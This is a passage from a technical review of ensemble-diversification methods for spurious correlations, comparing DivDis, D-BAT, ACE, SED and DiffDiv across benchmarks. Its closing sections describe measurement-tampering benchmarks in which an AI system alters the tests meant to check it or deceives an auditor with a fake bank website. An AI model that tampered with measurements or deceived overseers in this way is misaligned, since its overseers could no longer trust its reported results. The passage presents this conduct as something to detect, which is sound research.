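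| What head 2 does | Mutual information (nats) | DivDis label-distribution penalty | D-BAT agreement loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| answers by the animal | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| answers "cow" every time, 90% confident | 0 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| gives even odds every time | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| reverses head 1 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.20 |

Mutual information is the same for the animal rule as for a head that ignores the photograph. D-BAT's agreement loss is lower for a head that always gives even odds than for the animal rule, and much lower for one that reverses the other head's predictions. The source labels are the main protection against these three useless heads, because each of them mislabels or hedges on cows on grass or camels on sand. But if the network can tell target photographs from source photographs, a head can fit every source label and still behave in any of these three ways on the target data.

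### Heads that ignore the input

Suppose head 2 gives "cow" the same probability $c$ on every target input. For a batch of $B$ inputs, the estimated probability that both heads predict "cow" is

$$\frac{1}{B} \sum_{b=1}^{B} f_1(\text{cow} \mid x_b)\, c = c\, \hat{P}_1(\text{cow}) = \hat{P}_1(\text{cow})\, \hat{P}_2(\text{cow}).$$

The same holds for the other three label pairs. Every logarithm in the mutual information is then $\ln 1$, so the loss is zero whatever head 1 predicts. A head that always predicts "cow" has $c = 1$, and a head that gives both labels equal probability on every input has $c = 0.5$.

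DivDis's label-distribution penalty deals with only one of these cases. If the user expects equal class shares, the penalty is 0.69 at $c = 1$ but zero at $c = 0.5$. The penalty can therefore push a useless head from always predicting one class to predicting even odds, without making its output depend on the input.

Lee and colleagues ran DivDis with and without the penalty. The worst-group accuracy of the selected head was:

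| Task | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| CelebA-CC, mouth slightly open | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CelebA-CC, attractive | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair | 62.0% | 67.1% |
| CelebA-CC, heavy makeup | 67.4% | 73.5% |
| MultiNLI-CC | 67.6% | 71.5% |

The penalty helped on four tasks and made almost no difference on the other two. Without it, the selected Waterbirds-CC head still scored far above ERM's 7.0%, so that head had not collapsed to one class. The other head might have collapsed without affecting these scores. The assumed class shares don't need to be accurate. On the unmodified Waterbirds benchmark, an assumed share of 0.1 still gave a worst-group accuracy of nearly 80%.

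Hedging lowers mutual information less when the target data include ordinary photographs. Suppose both heads label the ordinary cows and camels with full confidence, as they must to fit the source labels, and give even odds only on the two conflicting photographs. Their mutual information is then 0.131 nats, much lower than the 0.693 of two identical confident heads, but it would be zero if one head followed the animal rule and the other the background rule. Hedging would also reach zero if all the target photographs were conflicting.

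Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis often recovered the two rules poorly on realistic datasets, which they attribute to its lack of a term that rewards confidence. Low accuracy alone doesn't show that hedging was the cause, but a user can check by measuring each head's average confidence on the target data. Hedging is less of a problem for ACE and D-BAT, whose losses favor confident disagreement.

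### Reversing the answer on unfamiliar inputs

The source labels discourage a head from reversing another everywhere, but they can't stop it from doing so only on target inputs.

Suppose all the source photographs were taken at midday and all the target photographs at dusk. A second model can use the same background rule as the first at midday and reverse it at dusk. It fits every source label and contradicts the first model on every target photograph. At dusk, it labels cows in the desert correctly but calls cows on grass camels. Mutual information would penalize a head that reversed every answer, but not one that reversed only its answers on the darker half of the dusk photographs, if darkness is unrelated to the background.

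According to Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT fails when telling source data from target data is easier than learning to use different features. They connect this limitation to the agreement weight $\alpha$, whose best value ranged from one millionth to 1 in their experiments. A large network can more easily find a shortcut for disagreeing on the target data, so it needs a smaller $\alpha$ than a small network such as LeNet does.

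Network size can't explain the whole range, though, because they used a ResNet-18 with $\alpha = 0.2$ on CIFAR-10 and with $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ on the everyday objects of Office-Home. They also attribute the range to how closely the target data resemble the source data. A smaller weight reduces the pressure toward useful disagreement as well as useless disagreement, so it helps only if the network finds the second rule easier to learn than the shortcut.

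Daniels and colleagues saw a related problem on unmodified Waterbirds. D-BAT performed extremely poorly when they chose checkpoints by total validation loss, which includes the disagreement term, and they suspect that it can "overfit" to that term. They instead chose checkpoints by accuracy on held-out source data. This excludes models whose disagreement lowers their source accuracy, but it would not exclude the midday-and-dusk model, which fits the source data perfectly.

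They also suggest adding a penalty from domain adaptation that makes the network's features similar on source and target data. This could remove differences such as the time of day, but making the features completely indistinguishable would also remove information the heads need. A network that recognizes both animals and backgrounds can always distinguish a desert cow from a source photograph, since no source photograph shows a cow in a desert. To make the two indistinguishable, the network would have to discard either the animal or the background. It is safer to collect target data that differ from the source data in little except how the features combine.

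Heads that learn shortcuts can still be useful for detecting outliers, meaning inputs that belong to none of the known classes. *Diversify and Conquer* (2025) trains several heads to develop different biases on unlabeled data, then treats inputs on which they disagree as likely outliers, whether or not any of the heads is right.

### When the first model was already right

The easy rule is sometimes the intended one. If the user wanted to classify the landscape, a first model that uses the background would be right about every photograph, and the second model would be wrong wherever it disagreed.

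The damage is limited if the user keeps the first model and can tell that it is the better one. A small $\alpha$ also helps, and Pagliardini and colleagues recommend it for this reason. Benoit and colleagues ran D-BAT with a pretrained ResNet-50 on Office-Home, which has no planted shortcut. The first model scored 58.3% and the second 58.2%, so the second model neither helped nor did harm.

Heads can also differ because of a feature unrelated to either rule. If one photographer took all the cow pictures and another took all the camel pictures, photographic style would predict every source label. A head that used style would have learned a real second rule, but not one the user wants, and the disagreement losses do not favor rules based on the animal over rules based on style.

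### Seven heads that disagree and are no better than chance

One might hope to solve this by training many heads and requiring every pair to disagree on at least half of the target data. Proposition 2 of Benoit and colleagues shows that this guarantees nothing. Their proof uses a Hadamard matrix, a square table of plus and minus signs in which any two rows match in exactly half of the columns. The one for four inputs is

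$$\begin{pmatrix} + & + & + & + \\ + & - & + & - \\ + & + & - & - \\ + & - & - & + \end{pmatrix}.$$

Reversing all the signs in each row gives four more rows. Let plus mean "cow" and minus mean "camel", so that each of the eight rows labels four target photographs. Now suppose the third row is the truth:

| Labeling | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truth | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
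| A | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| B | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| C | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| A reversed | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| B reversed | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| C reversed | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |
| truth reversed | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |

Any two of the seven wrong labelings agree on either two photographs or none. Yet none of the seven labels more than two photographs correctly, which is the average for random guessing. A sufficiently flexible network could produce all seven while fitting the source labels.

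Some of these pairs also minimize the actual training losses. B and C are statistically independent, predict both classes equally often and disagree once in each direction. If their predictions are confident, the DivDis loss is zero, and so is the ACE loss with a bound of 0.5. B and its reverse contradict each other on every photograph, so D-BAT's agreement loss is also zero. In each case, each head classifies half the photographs correctly.

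The construction works for any true labeling. Swapping "cow" and "camel" for one photograph in all eight rows leaves every pair's agreement unchanged, and enough such swaps can turn the third row into any labeling. For $N$ target inputs, the construction gives $2N - 1$ labelings that disagree this much, none of which is more than 50% accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for a prime number of classes $q$, where any two labelings agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs and none is correct on more than $1/q$ of them.

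(They state the two-class result for any number of inputs, but Hadamard matrices larger than two by two exist only when the size is a multiple of four. With three inputs, for example, no more than four labelings can differ from one another on at least two inputs, so there can be only three wrong ones and not five. This doesn't affect the argument, because matrices exist for every power of two.)

The proposition shows that bad sets of heads exist, but not that training finds them. A random labeling of the 1,199 target images in Waterbirds-CC has less than a one in 20 billion chance of getting at least 60% of them right. DivDis and D-BAT often do much better than chance, so something other than the disagreement loss must lead them to sensible rules. Marchant and colleagues suggest that their loss would give methods like D-BAT a more reliable theoretical basis, but it addresses only whether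 training finds disagreement, not whether the disagreement is useful.

### Heads follow the network's preferences

Benoit and colleagues looked for this influence by measuring how natural each head's labeling is for the network that produced it. They trained two new networks on the head's labels, starting from different random weights, and counted how often the two agreed on held-out images. The networks agree often if the labeling follows a pattern that this kind of network readily learns. If the labels are arbitrary, each network has to memorize them and learns little that helps it label new images.

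On CIFAR-10, the task was to separate five of the ten classes from the other five. As the spurious feature, Benoit and colleagues used a different way of dividing the images that networks learn even more readily. It predicted every source label but was unrelated to the labels in the target data. They ran a similar test on Waterbirds. In the table, accuracy means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for CIFAR-10:

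| Data and network | Agreement, true labels | Agreement, D-BAT | Agreement, DivDis | Accuracy, D-BAT | Accuracy, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 60.1% | 57.3% |
| CIFAR-10, multilayer perceptron | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 59.2% | 57.7% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 from scratch | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 25.3% | 28.9% |
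| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 pretrained | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 59.1% | 81.3% |

With random labels on the unfamiliar images, agreement was only 0.63 on CIFAR-10 and 0.55 on Waterbirds, so the heads' labelings were far from arbitrary. In most cases, the networks learned those labelings even more consistently than the true labels. This is good evidence that the pressure to disagree doesn't override a network's inductive biases.

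However, those preferences didn't lead to the intended rule. All the CIFAR-10 accuracies are close to chance. A mix rate of 0.5 doesn't suit D-BAT, which could explain its low accuracy, but it should suit DivDis. On Waterbirds, pretraining barely changed the agreement scores but raised DivDis's worst-group accuracy from 28.9% to 81.3%. The heads found easily learned patterns with and without pretraining, but those patterns had little to do with birds unless the network was pretrained.

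### Accuracy by architecture and pretraining

Benoit and colleagues then compared ten starting points. They used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, either untrained or pretrained on the photograph collection ImageNet. SwAV, SimCLRv2, MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO are ways of pretraining without labels. "Robust" is a network pretrained with labels to withstand small changes to the pixels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy on the 65 classes of Office-Home, for ERM, D-BAT's second model and the better of two DivDis heads:

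| Starting point | Waterbirds-CC: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ERM | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, untrained | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ViT, untrained | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
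| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

On Waterbirds-CC, switching from the best starting point to the second best lowered D-BAT's score by about 10 points and DivDis's by 21. No starting point was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which would work well either. The MAE transformer had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but it scored well below the best starting point on both datasets.

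On Office-Home, a better network helps mostly because it is a better classifier, with or without disagreement. D-BAT's accuracy closely follows ERM's and is never more than about six points higher, while DivDis is below ERM for seven of the ten starting points. On Waterbirds-CC, the benefit of disagreement itself depends on the network. D-BAT adds 44 points to the MAE transformer but only half a point to the MoCo-v2 network, which started with a higher score.

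ImageNet's labeled classes include dozens of bird species, which may be why pretraining with labels worked best on Waterbirds-CC. A network that recognizes kinds of birds can classify by the bird when the loss discourages using the background. That can't be the whole explanation, because the transformer was pretrained with the same ImageNet labels and did worse with DivDis than with ERM.

The DivDis scores are lower here than in the original paper, where a ResNet-50 reached 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC. For a fair comparison with D-BAT, Benoit and colleagues turned off the image augmentation that DivDis normally uses and used a different copy of the dataset. They also tuned only a few settings for each network, so more tuning might raise some of the lowest scores.

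### Reversing the winner by changing the unlabeled data

The best network also depends on the target data. Benoit and colleagues showed this for D-BAT in an experiment with fixed source data. The task was again to separate five CIFAR-10 classes from the other five. They prepared two spurious labelings, one that a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a simple fully connected network) tends to learn and one that a ResNet-18 tends to learn. Both labelings matched the true label on all of the roughly 12,000 source images, so the first MLP learned the first labeling and the first ResNet-18 learned the second.

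They then built two sets of about 24,000 target images. In one, the MLP's shortcut was always wrong and the ResNet's was right half the time. In the other, the roles were reversed. They later repeated the experiment with a vision transformer in place of the MLP. D-BAT's test accuracy was:

| Shortcut that is always wrong on the target data | Rival network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| the MLP's | MLP: 89.2% | 56.7% |
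| the ResNet's | MLP: 55.4% | 77.0% |
| the transformer's | Transformer: 76.4% | 58.1% |
| the ResNet's | Transformer: 68.1% | 79.0% |

Changing only the unlabeled images thus reversed which network succeeded. The mix rate explains why. For the successful network, the first model is wrong about every target image, so the mix rate is 1, which suits D-BAT, while for the other network it is 0.5. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed the target data from one set to the other, one network's accuracy fell steadily as the other's rose.

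These networks may have scored highly without learning to recognize the objects. The test images came from the same distribution as the target images, so the shortcut was wrong on all of them too. A second model that memorized the source images and reversed the shortcut everywhere else would score close to 100%, so an accuracy of 89.2% could come from the midday-and-dusk trick. A test set in which the shortcut was right half the time would distinguish this trick from object recognition.

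Benoit and colleagues compare their construction to an adversarial attack, since they chose the images knowing each network's biases. Users are unlikely to meet such an extreme case by accident. But the mix rate depends on both the data and the first model, so switching to another network may change it even if the data stay the same.

### Later tests on pretrained networks

Daniels and colleagues used BERT, a pretrained language model, for the text task in their main comparison. They also used ACE and DivDis to train two larger language models to detect measurement tampering, which means telling real successes from cases in which an AI agent tampered with the measurements to hide a bad outcome. The larger models were CodeGen-350M, for a task about guarding a diamond, and Pythia-1B, for a task about generated stories. The source data for measurement tampering detection contain only trustworthy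 measurements.

Both methods beat two simple baselines on both tasks, and ACE beat DivDis, especially on the stories. The best method was a specialized one that looks for measurements that contradict each other. ACE came within one percentage point of it on the diamond task, measured by how reliably a method ranks real successes above fake ones. These results show that disagreement training can work on language models, but not how much the choice of model matters, since the task changed along with the model. The cases that might involve tampering were harder than the source cases throughout, which Daniels and colleagues note could make it easier for heads to disagree where the true rules agree.

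*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests a related idea by adapting several copies of a network to corrupted images, such as foggy ones, while the network is in use. Pushing the copies apart through their gradients raised average accuracy by 3.2 points on a vision transformer and 2.5 on a ResNet-50 compared with DeYO, an existing method that adapts a single copy. This supports keeping several candidate rules on both architectures, but it doesn't test DivDis or D-BAT because the experiments didn't include a shortcut that predicted every training label.

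### How many heads to train

If two heads might both miss the intended rule, training more of them seems an obvious precaution. Lee and colleagues tested this on a collage task of the kind Teney and colleagues had used. Each input combines a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In the source data all four pictures predict the label, while in the target data they are unrelated to one another. For each picture, Lee and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever head followed it best:

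| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two heads | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| four heads | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| upper bound | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two on every picture, most of all on the house number. Part of the gain is automatic, because the best of four scores tends to be higher than the best of two. Two heads also can't represent four separate rules. A head that follows the digit 98% of the time can match an unrelated picture only about half the time, so the other head presumably mixed the house number and the clothing. Even with four heads, accuracy on the photograph was barely above chance. On larger versions of the images, four heads again did better on everything except the digit, where they were about a percentage point worse.

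By contrast, Benoit and colleagues found that extra classifiers did not make up for a less suitable starting network on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home. They trained up to five classifiers from the second-best starting network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1%, and the next three scored between 44.5% and 45.5%. The best DivDis head stayed between 48.4% and 51.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. On Office-Home, a third D-BAT model added 0.7 points, while the best DivDis head fell from 55.9% with two heads to 53.1% with five.

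The number of useful features may explain the difference. The collage has four by design, but Waterbirds-CC has two obvious ones. In the example with four photographs, only two other confident rules fit the source labels using just the animal and the background. One predicts "cow" only if both features suggest a cow, and the other predicts "cow" if either does. These are the two mixtures that ACE's single quota allows, and each has mutual information of 0.216 nats with the animal rule and the same with the background rule. So once two DivDis heads have learned the animal and the background, a third confident head can be independent of both only by using something else, which may well be irrelevant. A third D-BAT model has a different problem, because its loss favors even odds wherever the first two confidently contradict each other.

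With 64 DivDis heads on Waterbirds-CC, the best head had a lower worst-group accuracy than with only a few. Based on a preliminary investigation, Benoit and colleagues suspect that with more than about eight heads, training no longer minimizes the disagreement loss well, because the loss is an average over all pairs. Their formula supports this, since it adds up the heads' source losses but averages the disagreement. With $K$ heads, the share of the disagreement loss that involves any one head is $2/K$. The pressure on each of 64 heads to differ is therefore 1/32 of what it is with two heads, while the pressure to fit the source labels stays the same. A larger penalty weight could offset this. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalizing the most similar pair instead of the average, so that the other 2,015 pairs can't mask two near-identical heads.

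## Where the unlabeled inputs come from

A disagreement loss cannot separate two rules that agree on all the target data, so the user needs unlabeled inputs on which the rules conflict, and enough of them for the chosen loss. Lee and colleagues call access to target data a "mild additional assumption". Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, object that such data are often hard to obtain and costly to collect.

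Whether suitable unlabeled inputs are available depends largely on when the user trains the classifiers. Once a classifier is in use, the user can save the unlabeled inputs it receives and train new heads on them. Before deployment, the user may have only more data like the labeled data, such as photos in which every cow is on grass.

A developer who already suspects that a classifier relies on the background could photograph cows in a desert. The developer would know what those pictures show, so could label them with almost no effort and add them to an ordinary training set as exceptions. Unlabeled data are most useful to someone who doesn't know the shortcut but has a broad collection of inputs that happens to include cases where it fails.

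### What the experiments supplied

Most of the experiments used target data that closely resembled the test data. For Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and MultiNLI-CC, Lee and colleagues used the original validation sets without the labels. For MNIST-CIFAR, they paired validation digits and photographs at random. They describe the setting as close to *transductive learning*, in which the learner sees the unlabeled test inputs in advance.

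The Waterbirds validation set is unusually helpful because about half of its 1,199 images contradict the background rule. A sample of the same size would contain about 60 such images if it had the same proportions as the original training set, and none if it resembled the Waterbirds-CC source data.

Camelyon17, the tumor dataset, is closer to what a developer faces in practice. Its training, validation and test images come from different hospitals. Lee and colleagues trained DivDis on 455,954 labeled images and used 600,030 unlabeled ones from the validation hospital as target data. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy on images from the test hospital.

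### Replacing the test data with related data

Pagliardini and colleagues measured how much this resemblance matters to D-BAT. They trained it once with unlabeled data from the test distribution and once with a substitute, and tested on the original kind of data both times. One of their tasks was colored MNIST, in which each digit has its own color in the source data and a random color in the test data. The intended rule goes by the digit's shape. The table gives the accuracy of the better of two models, and the last column shows how much of D-BAT's gain over ERM remained with the substitute:

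| Task | Substitute target data | ERM | D-BAT, test-like data | D-BAT, substitute | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digits 5 to 9 in random colors | 12.3%, then 27.1% | 90.2% | 90.1% | see below |
| MNIST-Fashion | 0s and 1s beside other clothing | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% | 86% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 0s and 1s beside other photographs | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% | 34% |
| Camelyon17 | images from another hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% | 66% |

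The two Colored MNIST scores come from different tasks, so the apparent lack of any loss may be misleading. For the second task, Pagliardini and colleagues removed digits 5 to 9 from the training and test data to make those digits unfamiliar. This cut the number of classes from ten to five, which doubles the accuracy of random guessing. Even ERM's accuracy more than doubled from the first task to the second. D-BAT clearly still works with the substitute inputs, but measuring how much accuracy it loses would require a comparison on the same five digits.

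The substitutes for the three artificial tasks have the same format as the test images and contain the same easy feature, but paired with something not seen in training. In MNIST-CIFAR, for example, a 0 or a 1 appears beside a frog or a cat. The first model uses the digit, so it labels an image of a 0 and a frog "car", and the second model lowers its loss by answering "truck". Neither answer is right, but a second model that used the digit in the same way would also answer "car", so training it to disagree on these images helps push it away from the digit.

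However, disagreeing on the frog doesn't push the second model toward the features that distinguish cars from trucks. The model could also keep using the digit and reverse its answer whenever the photograph shows no vehicle. This may be why MNIST-CIFAR lost the most accuracy. Six of the eight unused classes in CIFAR-10 are animals, which a network can probably tell from vehicles more easily than it can tell cars from trucks. The unused clothing in MNIST-Fashion includes shirts and pullovers, which look much more like coats than animals look like vehicles. Cars and trucks are also hard to tell apart, since D-BAT reached only 73.3% even with ideal target data. Pagliardini and colleagues didn't test these explanations.

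On Camelyon17, images from a different hospital were still a good substitute for those from the test hospital, probably because they vary in some of the same ways. Nobody planted a shortcut in this dataset, so it is less clear what the second model learned to ignore. The developer would also need some labels from the substitute hospital, because Pagliardini and colleagues used them to choose models and settings. DivDis also used the validation hospital's images, so its 90.4% is better compared with the 88.8% D-BAT reached with those images than with the 93.1% it reached with the test hospital's.

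(Pagliardini and colleagues ran the same test on Office-Home, with artworks as a substitute for real-world photographs. D-BAT's better model gained 0.7 points over ERM with the photographs and nothing with the artworks. Both differences are within the variation between runs, so this dataset says little about substitutes.)

### Changing the training images slightly

A developer with no suitable collection could try to make conflicting inputs from the source data. Pagliardini and colleagues considered starting from a source input $x$ and searching for a small change $\delta$ that makes the two models disagree:

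$$\delta^{\star} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} A(h_1, h_2; x + \delta).$$

Here $A$ is D-BAT's agreement loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The search follows the gradient for several steps and returns to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it. The second model then trains to disagree on the changed inputs.

This worked for points in a plane, in the task where either one vertical line or several horizontal lines can separate the classes. Moving a point a short distance there can take it away from the labeled data into empty space, where the two boundaries classify it differently.

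Searching for inputs on which two models disagree failed on images with deep networks. A change too small for a person to notice can reverse a deep network's answer, and the search nearly always finds such a change. A photograph of a cow on grass still shows a cow on grass after the change, but two models that both rely on the background can disagree about it because they respond differently to the noise. The second model can therefore disagree with the first without learning to use the animal.

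### Generating new combinations

Scimeca and colleagues generated the target data with a *diffusion model*, a network that learns to turn random noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. Their method, DiffDiv, trains this network only on source images in which all the features are completely correlated, yet some of the generated images combine the features in new ways.

Whether a diffusion model generates new combinations of features depends on how long it trains. Scimeca and colleagues tested this on ColorDSprites, a collection of simple colored shapes, using a nearly perfect classifier to count the new combinations. Early in training, new combinations were common but the images didn't look much like the data. In a later stage, which they call "originative", there were fewer new combinations but the images were more realistic. After still more training, the model reproduced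 the source data almost exactly and new combinations became rare, so a better image generator can be a worse source of unlabeled inputs.

A user has no such classifier for a new dataset. Scimeca and colleagues found that, at the useful stage, the ensemble's disagreement increases greatly with little loss of source accuracy. Using this signal to find the stage requires training an ensemble on images from each of several stages.

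In the main experiments, they generated 3,000 images for each dataset without removing bad ones. They then trained 100 separate ResNet-18 networks to fit the source labels and disagree on the generated images. For comparison, they repeated this with real images in which the features were not correlated. They tried five disagreement losses, including the mutual information loss that DivDis uses.

Besides ColorDSprites, they used two collections of faces, UTKFace and CelebA. Without a disagreement loss, all 100 networks relied on the same feature in each dataset: color, ethnicity or pale skin. The table shows the largest share of networks that moved to another feature under any of the five losses, and what this did to average accuracy on held-out source data:

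| Dataset | Moved, real images | Moved, generated images | Source accuracy, no disagreement | Source accuracy, generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites | 16% | 11% | 100% | about 79% |
| UTKFace | 38% | 23% | 92% | 82% |
| CelebA | 14% | 9% | 86% | 65% |

(For real images on ColorDSprites, the paper's text gives 14%, but its results for one of the losses give 16%.)

The generated images broke some networks' dependence on the shortcut without any data from outside the source distribution. Most networks still used it, and even with real images only a minority stopped. The loss of source accuracy also makes the result harder to interpret. Scimeca and colleagues assigned each network to the feature that best predicted its answers on special test sets. CelebA had only two features to choose from, so a network that had learned neither well could count as having abandoned the shortcut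 if the other feature predicted its answers slightly better.

The DivDis loss did worse than these best results. With generated images, it moved 6% of the networks on ColorDSprites, 2% on UTKFace and none on CelebA. The amount of target data may be part of the reason. When Scimeca and colleagues used as many real uncorrelated images as source images, the share of networks the loss moved on UTKFace rose from 6% to 24%.

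Generated images also have the midday-and-dusk problem. If they contain visible flaws that real photographs lack, a network can detect those flaws and reverse its usual answers only on the generated images. Training the diffusion model for longer would remove some flaws, but it would also remove the new combinations.

*SAGE* (2026) uses generated images to replace the hand-balanced validation set in a method that retrains only a network's last layer on balanced data. The generated set gave 82.6% against 62.8% for the hand-balanced one on CelebA, and 73.4% against 69.5% on MetaShift, another collection of photographs. On Waterbirds it was slightly worse, with at most 88.6% against 89.7%. The comparison left out the repeated sampling and regularization that the retraining method normally uses, which may explain part of the large gap on CelebA. These results are encouraging for synthetic data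 on natural photographs, but the method uses the images as balanced examples for retraining and doesn't train heads to disagree on them.

### Hard examples from the training set

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, dispense with separate target data altogether. Their method, SED, makes models disagree on the training examples that the ensemble finds hardest. Let $\ell_n$ be the classification loss of the ensemble's averaged output on example $n$, and $\bar{\ell}$ the average of this loss over the batch. The example's disagreement weight is

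$$w_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}}.$$

Suppose a batch has four photographs with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7. The average is 0.5, so the three easy photographs each get a weight of 0.4 and the hard one gets 6.8. Early in training, when all the losses might be near 2, every photograph would get a weight of 0.5. The formula keeps disagreement weak until the ensemble is good enough for its losses to distinguish hard examples from easy ones.

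The training loss is the ordinary classification loss plus D-BAT's agreement loss, which is multiplied by these weights. To save time, SED applies the agreement loss to one random pair of models per batch. In the main experiments, the models shared a large, frozen, pretrained vision transformer, and only their last two layers were trained.

Rubinstein and colleagues tested four models on the unmodified Waterbirds benchmark, without random pairing. DivDis and a version of D-BAT that trains all its models at once used the validation images as target data, while SED used only the training set. Worst-group accuracy was:

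| Method | Best of four models | Four models averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| D-BAT, trained in parallel | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

(The paper's text gives 83.2% for SED's best model.)

SED's best model beat ERM's by seven points with no extra data. But the Waterbirds training set contains 240 birds on the "wrong" background, exactly the images that are hard for a model that relies on the background. Waterbirds-CC leaves these images out, so its hardest images might be blurry or wrongly labeled, but none would show a landbird on water. SED can therefore find conflicting inputs only if some training images break the correlation.

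SED also appeared to help on ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images. Rubinstein and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. The ensembles below have five models, whose outputs are averaged:

| Method | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 37.9% | 44.7% |
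| D-BAT, trained in parallel | 37.8% | 45.2% |
| SED, one random pair per batch | 42.4% | 48.1% |
| SED, all five models in every batch | 37.6% | 44.9% |

The last two rows suggest that the hard examples contributed little to the improvement. The gain disappeared when every model took part in each batch, even though SED still used the same weights. Rubinstein and colleagues observe that random pairing sometimes makes models more diverse even without a disagreement loss. Random pairing is also faster, at 53 seconds per epoch compared with 585.

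They also tried a simpler way to select hard examples. They took the 18,002 training images on which a pretrained model was less than 20% confident, trained the models to disagree on those, and used the labels only for the rest. This avoids training the models to fit a label and disagree with each other on the same image. Accuracy on ImageNet-R was about the same, at 48.5%.

Target data that resemble the test data don't always improve an averaged ensemble. With the DivDis loss, accuracy on ImageNet-R was 45.2% when the target data came from ImageNet-A, but 41.8% when they came from ImageNet-R itself. This is plausibly because some heads learn wrong answers for the test images, and the average includes those heads.

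To detect unfamiliar inputs, *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) makes heads disagree on blurred training images. In a blurred picture of a cow on grass, though, the background still predicts the correct label.

### Detecting tampered measurements

In some applications, a developer does have unlabeled inputs that may contain conflicts. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) considers an AI system that people train to achieve an outcome they can observe only through several measurements. The system might instead tamper with the measurements, as when a coding model alters the tests meant to check its program.

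The labeled data are a *trusted set* of simple cases in which people can rule out tampering. The *untrusted set* contains harder cases. Tampering succeeds in some of them, but nobody knows which. Roger and colleagues suggest that such sets could arise when a developer trains a system to imitate people and then to score well on the measurements.

This closely matches the cows and camels problem. The intended rule is "the outcome happened" and the spurious rule is "all the measurements are positive". The two rules agree on every trusted case and conflict on *fake positives*, which are cases where every measurement is positive but the outcome didn't happen.

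Daniels and colleagues tested ACE and DivDis on two of the benchmark's datasets. The first, Diamond in a Vault, consists of short Python programs. Each program starts with a diamond in a vault, and then a "protector" and a "robber" take several actions. Three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the vault's printed description mentions a diamond. In one fake positive, the robber takes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, while the protector has changed the vault's code so that the other two measurements also pass.

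The second dataset, Generated Stories, contains stories by the language model GPT-4 about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories, the system plans to deceive an auditor instead of earning the money, for instance with a fake bank website. GPT-4 also predicts what the auditor would find in three checks, which serve as the measurements, and supplies the "true" answer about whether the money is there.

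| | Diamond in a Vault | Generated Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted training examples | 5,000 | about 420 |
| Untrusted training examples | 20,000 | about 3,400 |
| Fake positives, share of untrusted examples | 10% | about 15% |
| Fake positives, share of untrusted examples with all measurements positive | 20% | about 45% |
| Language model | CodeGen-350M | Pythia-1B |

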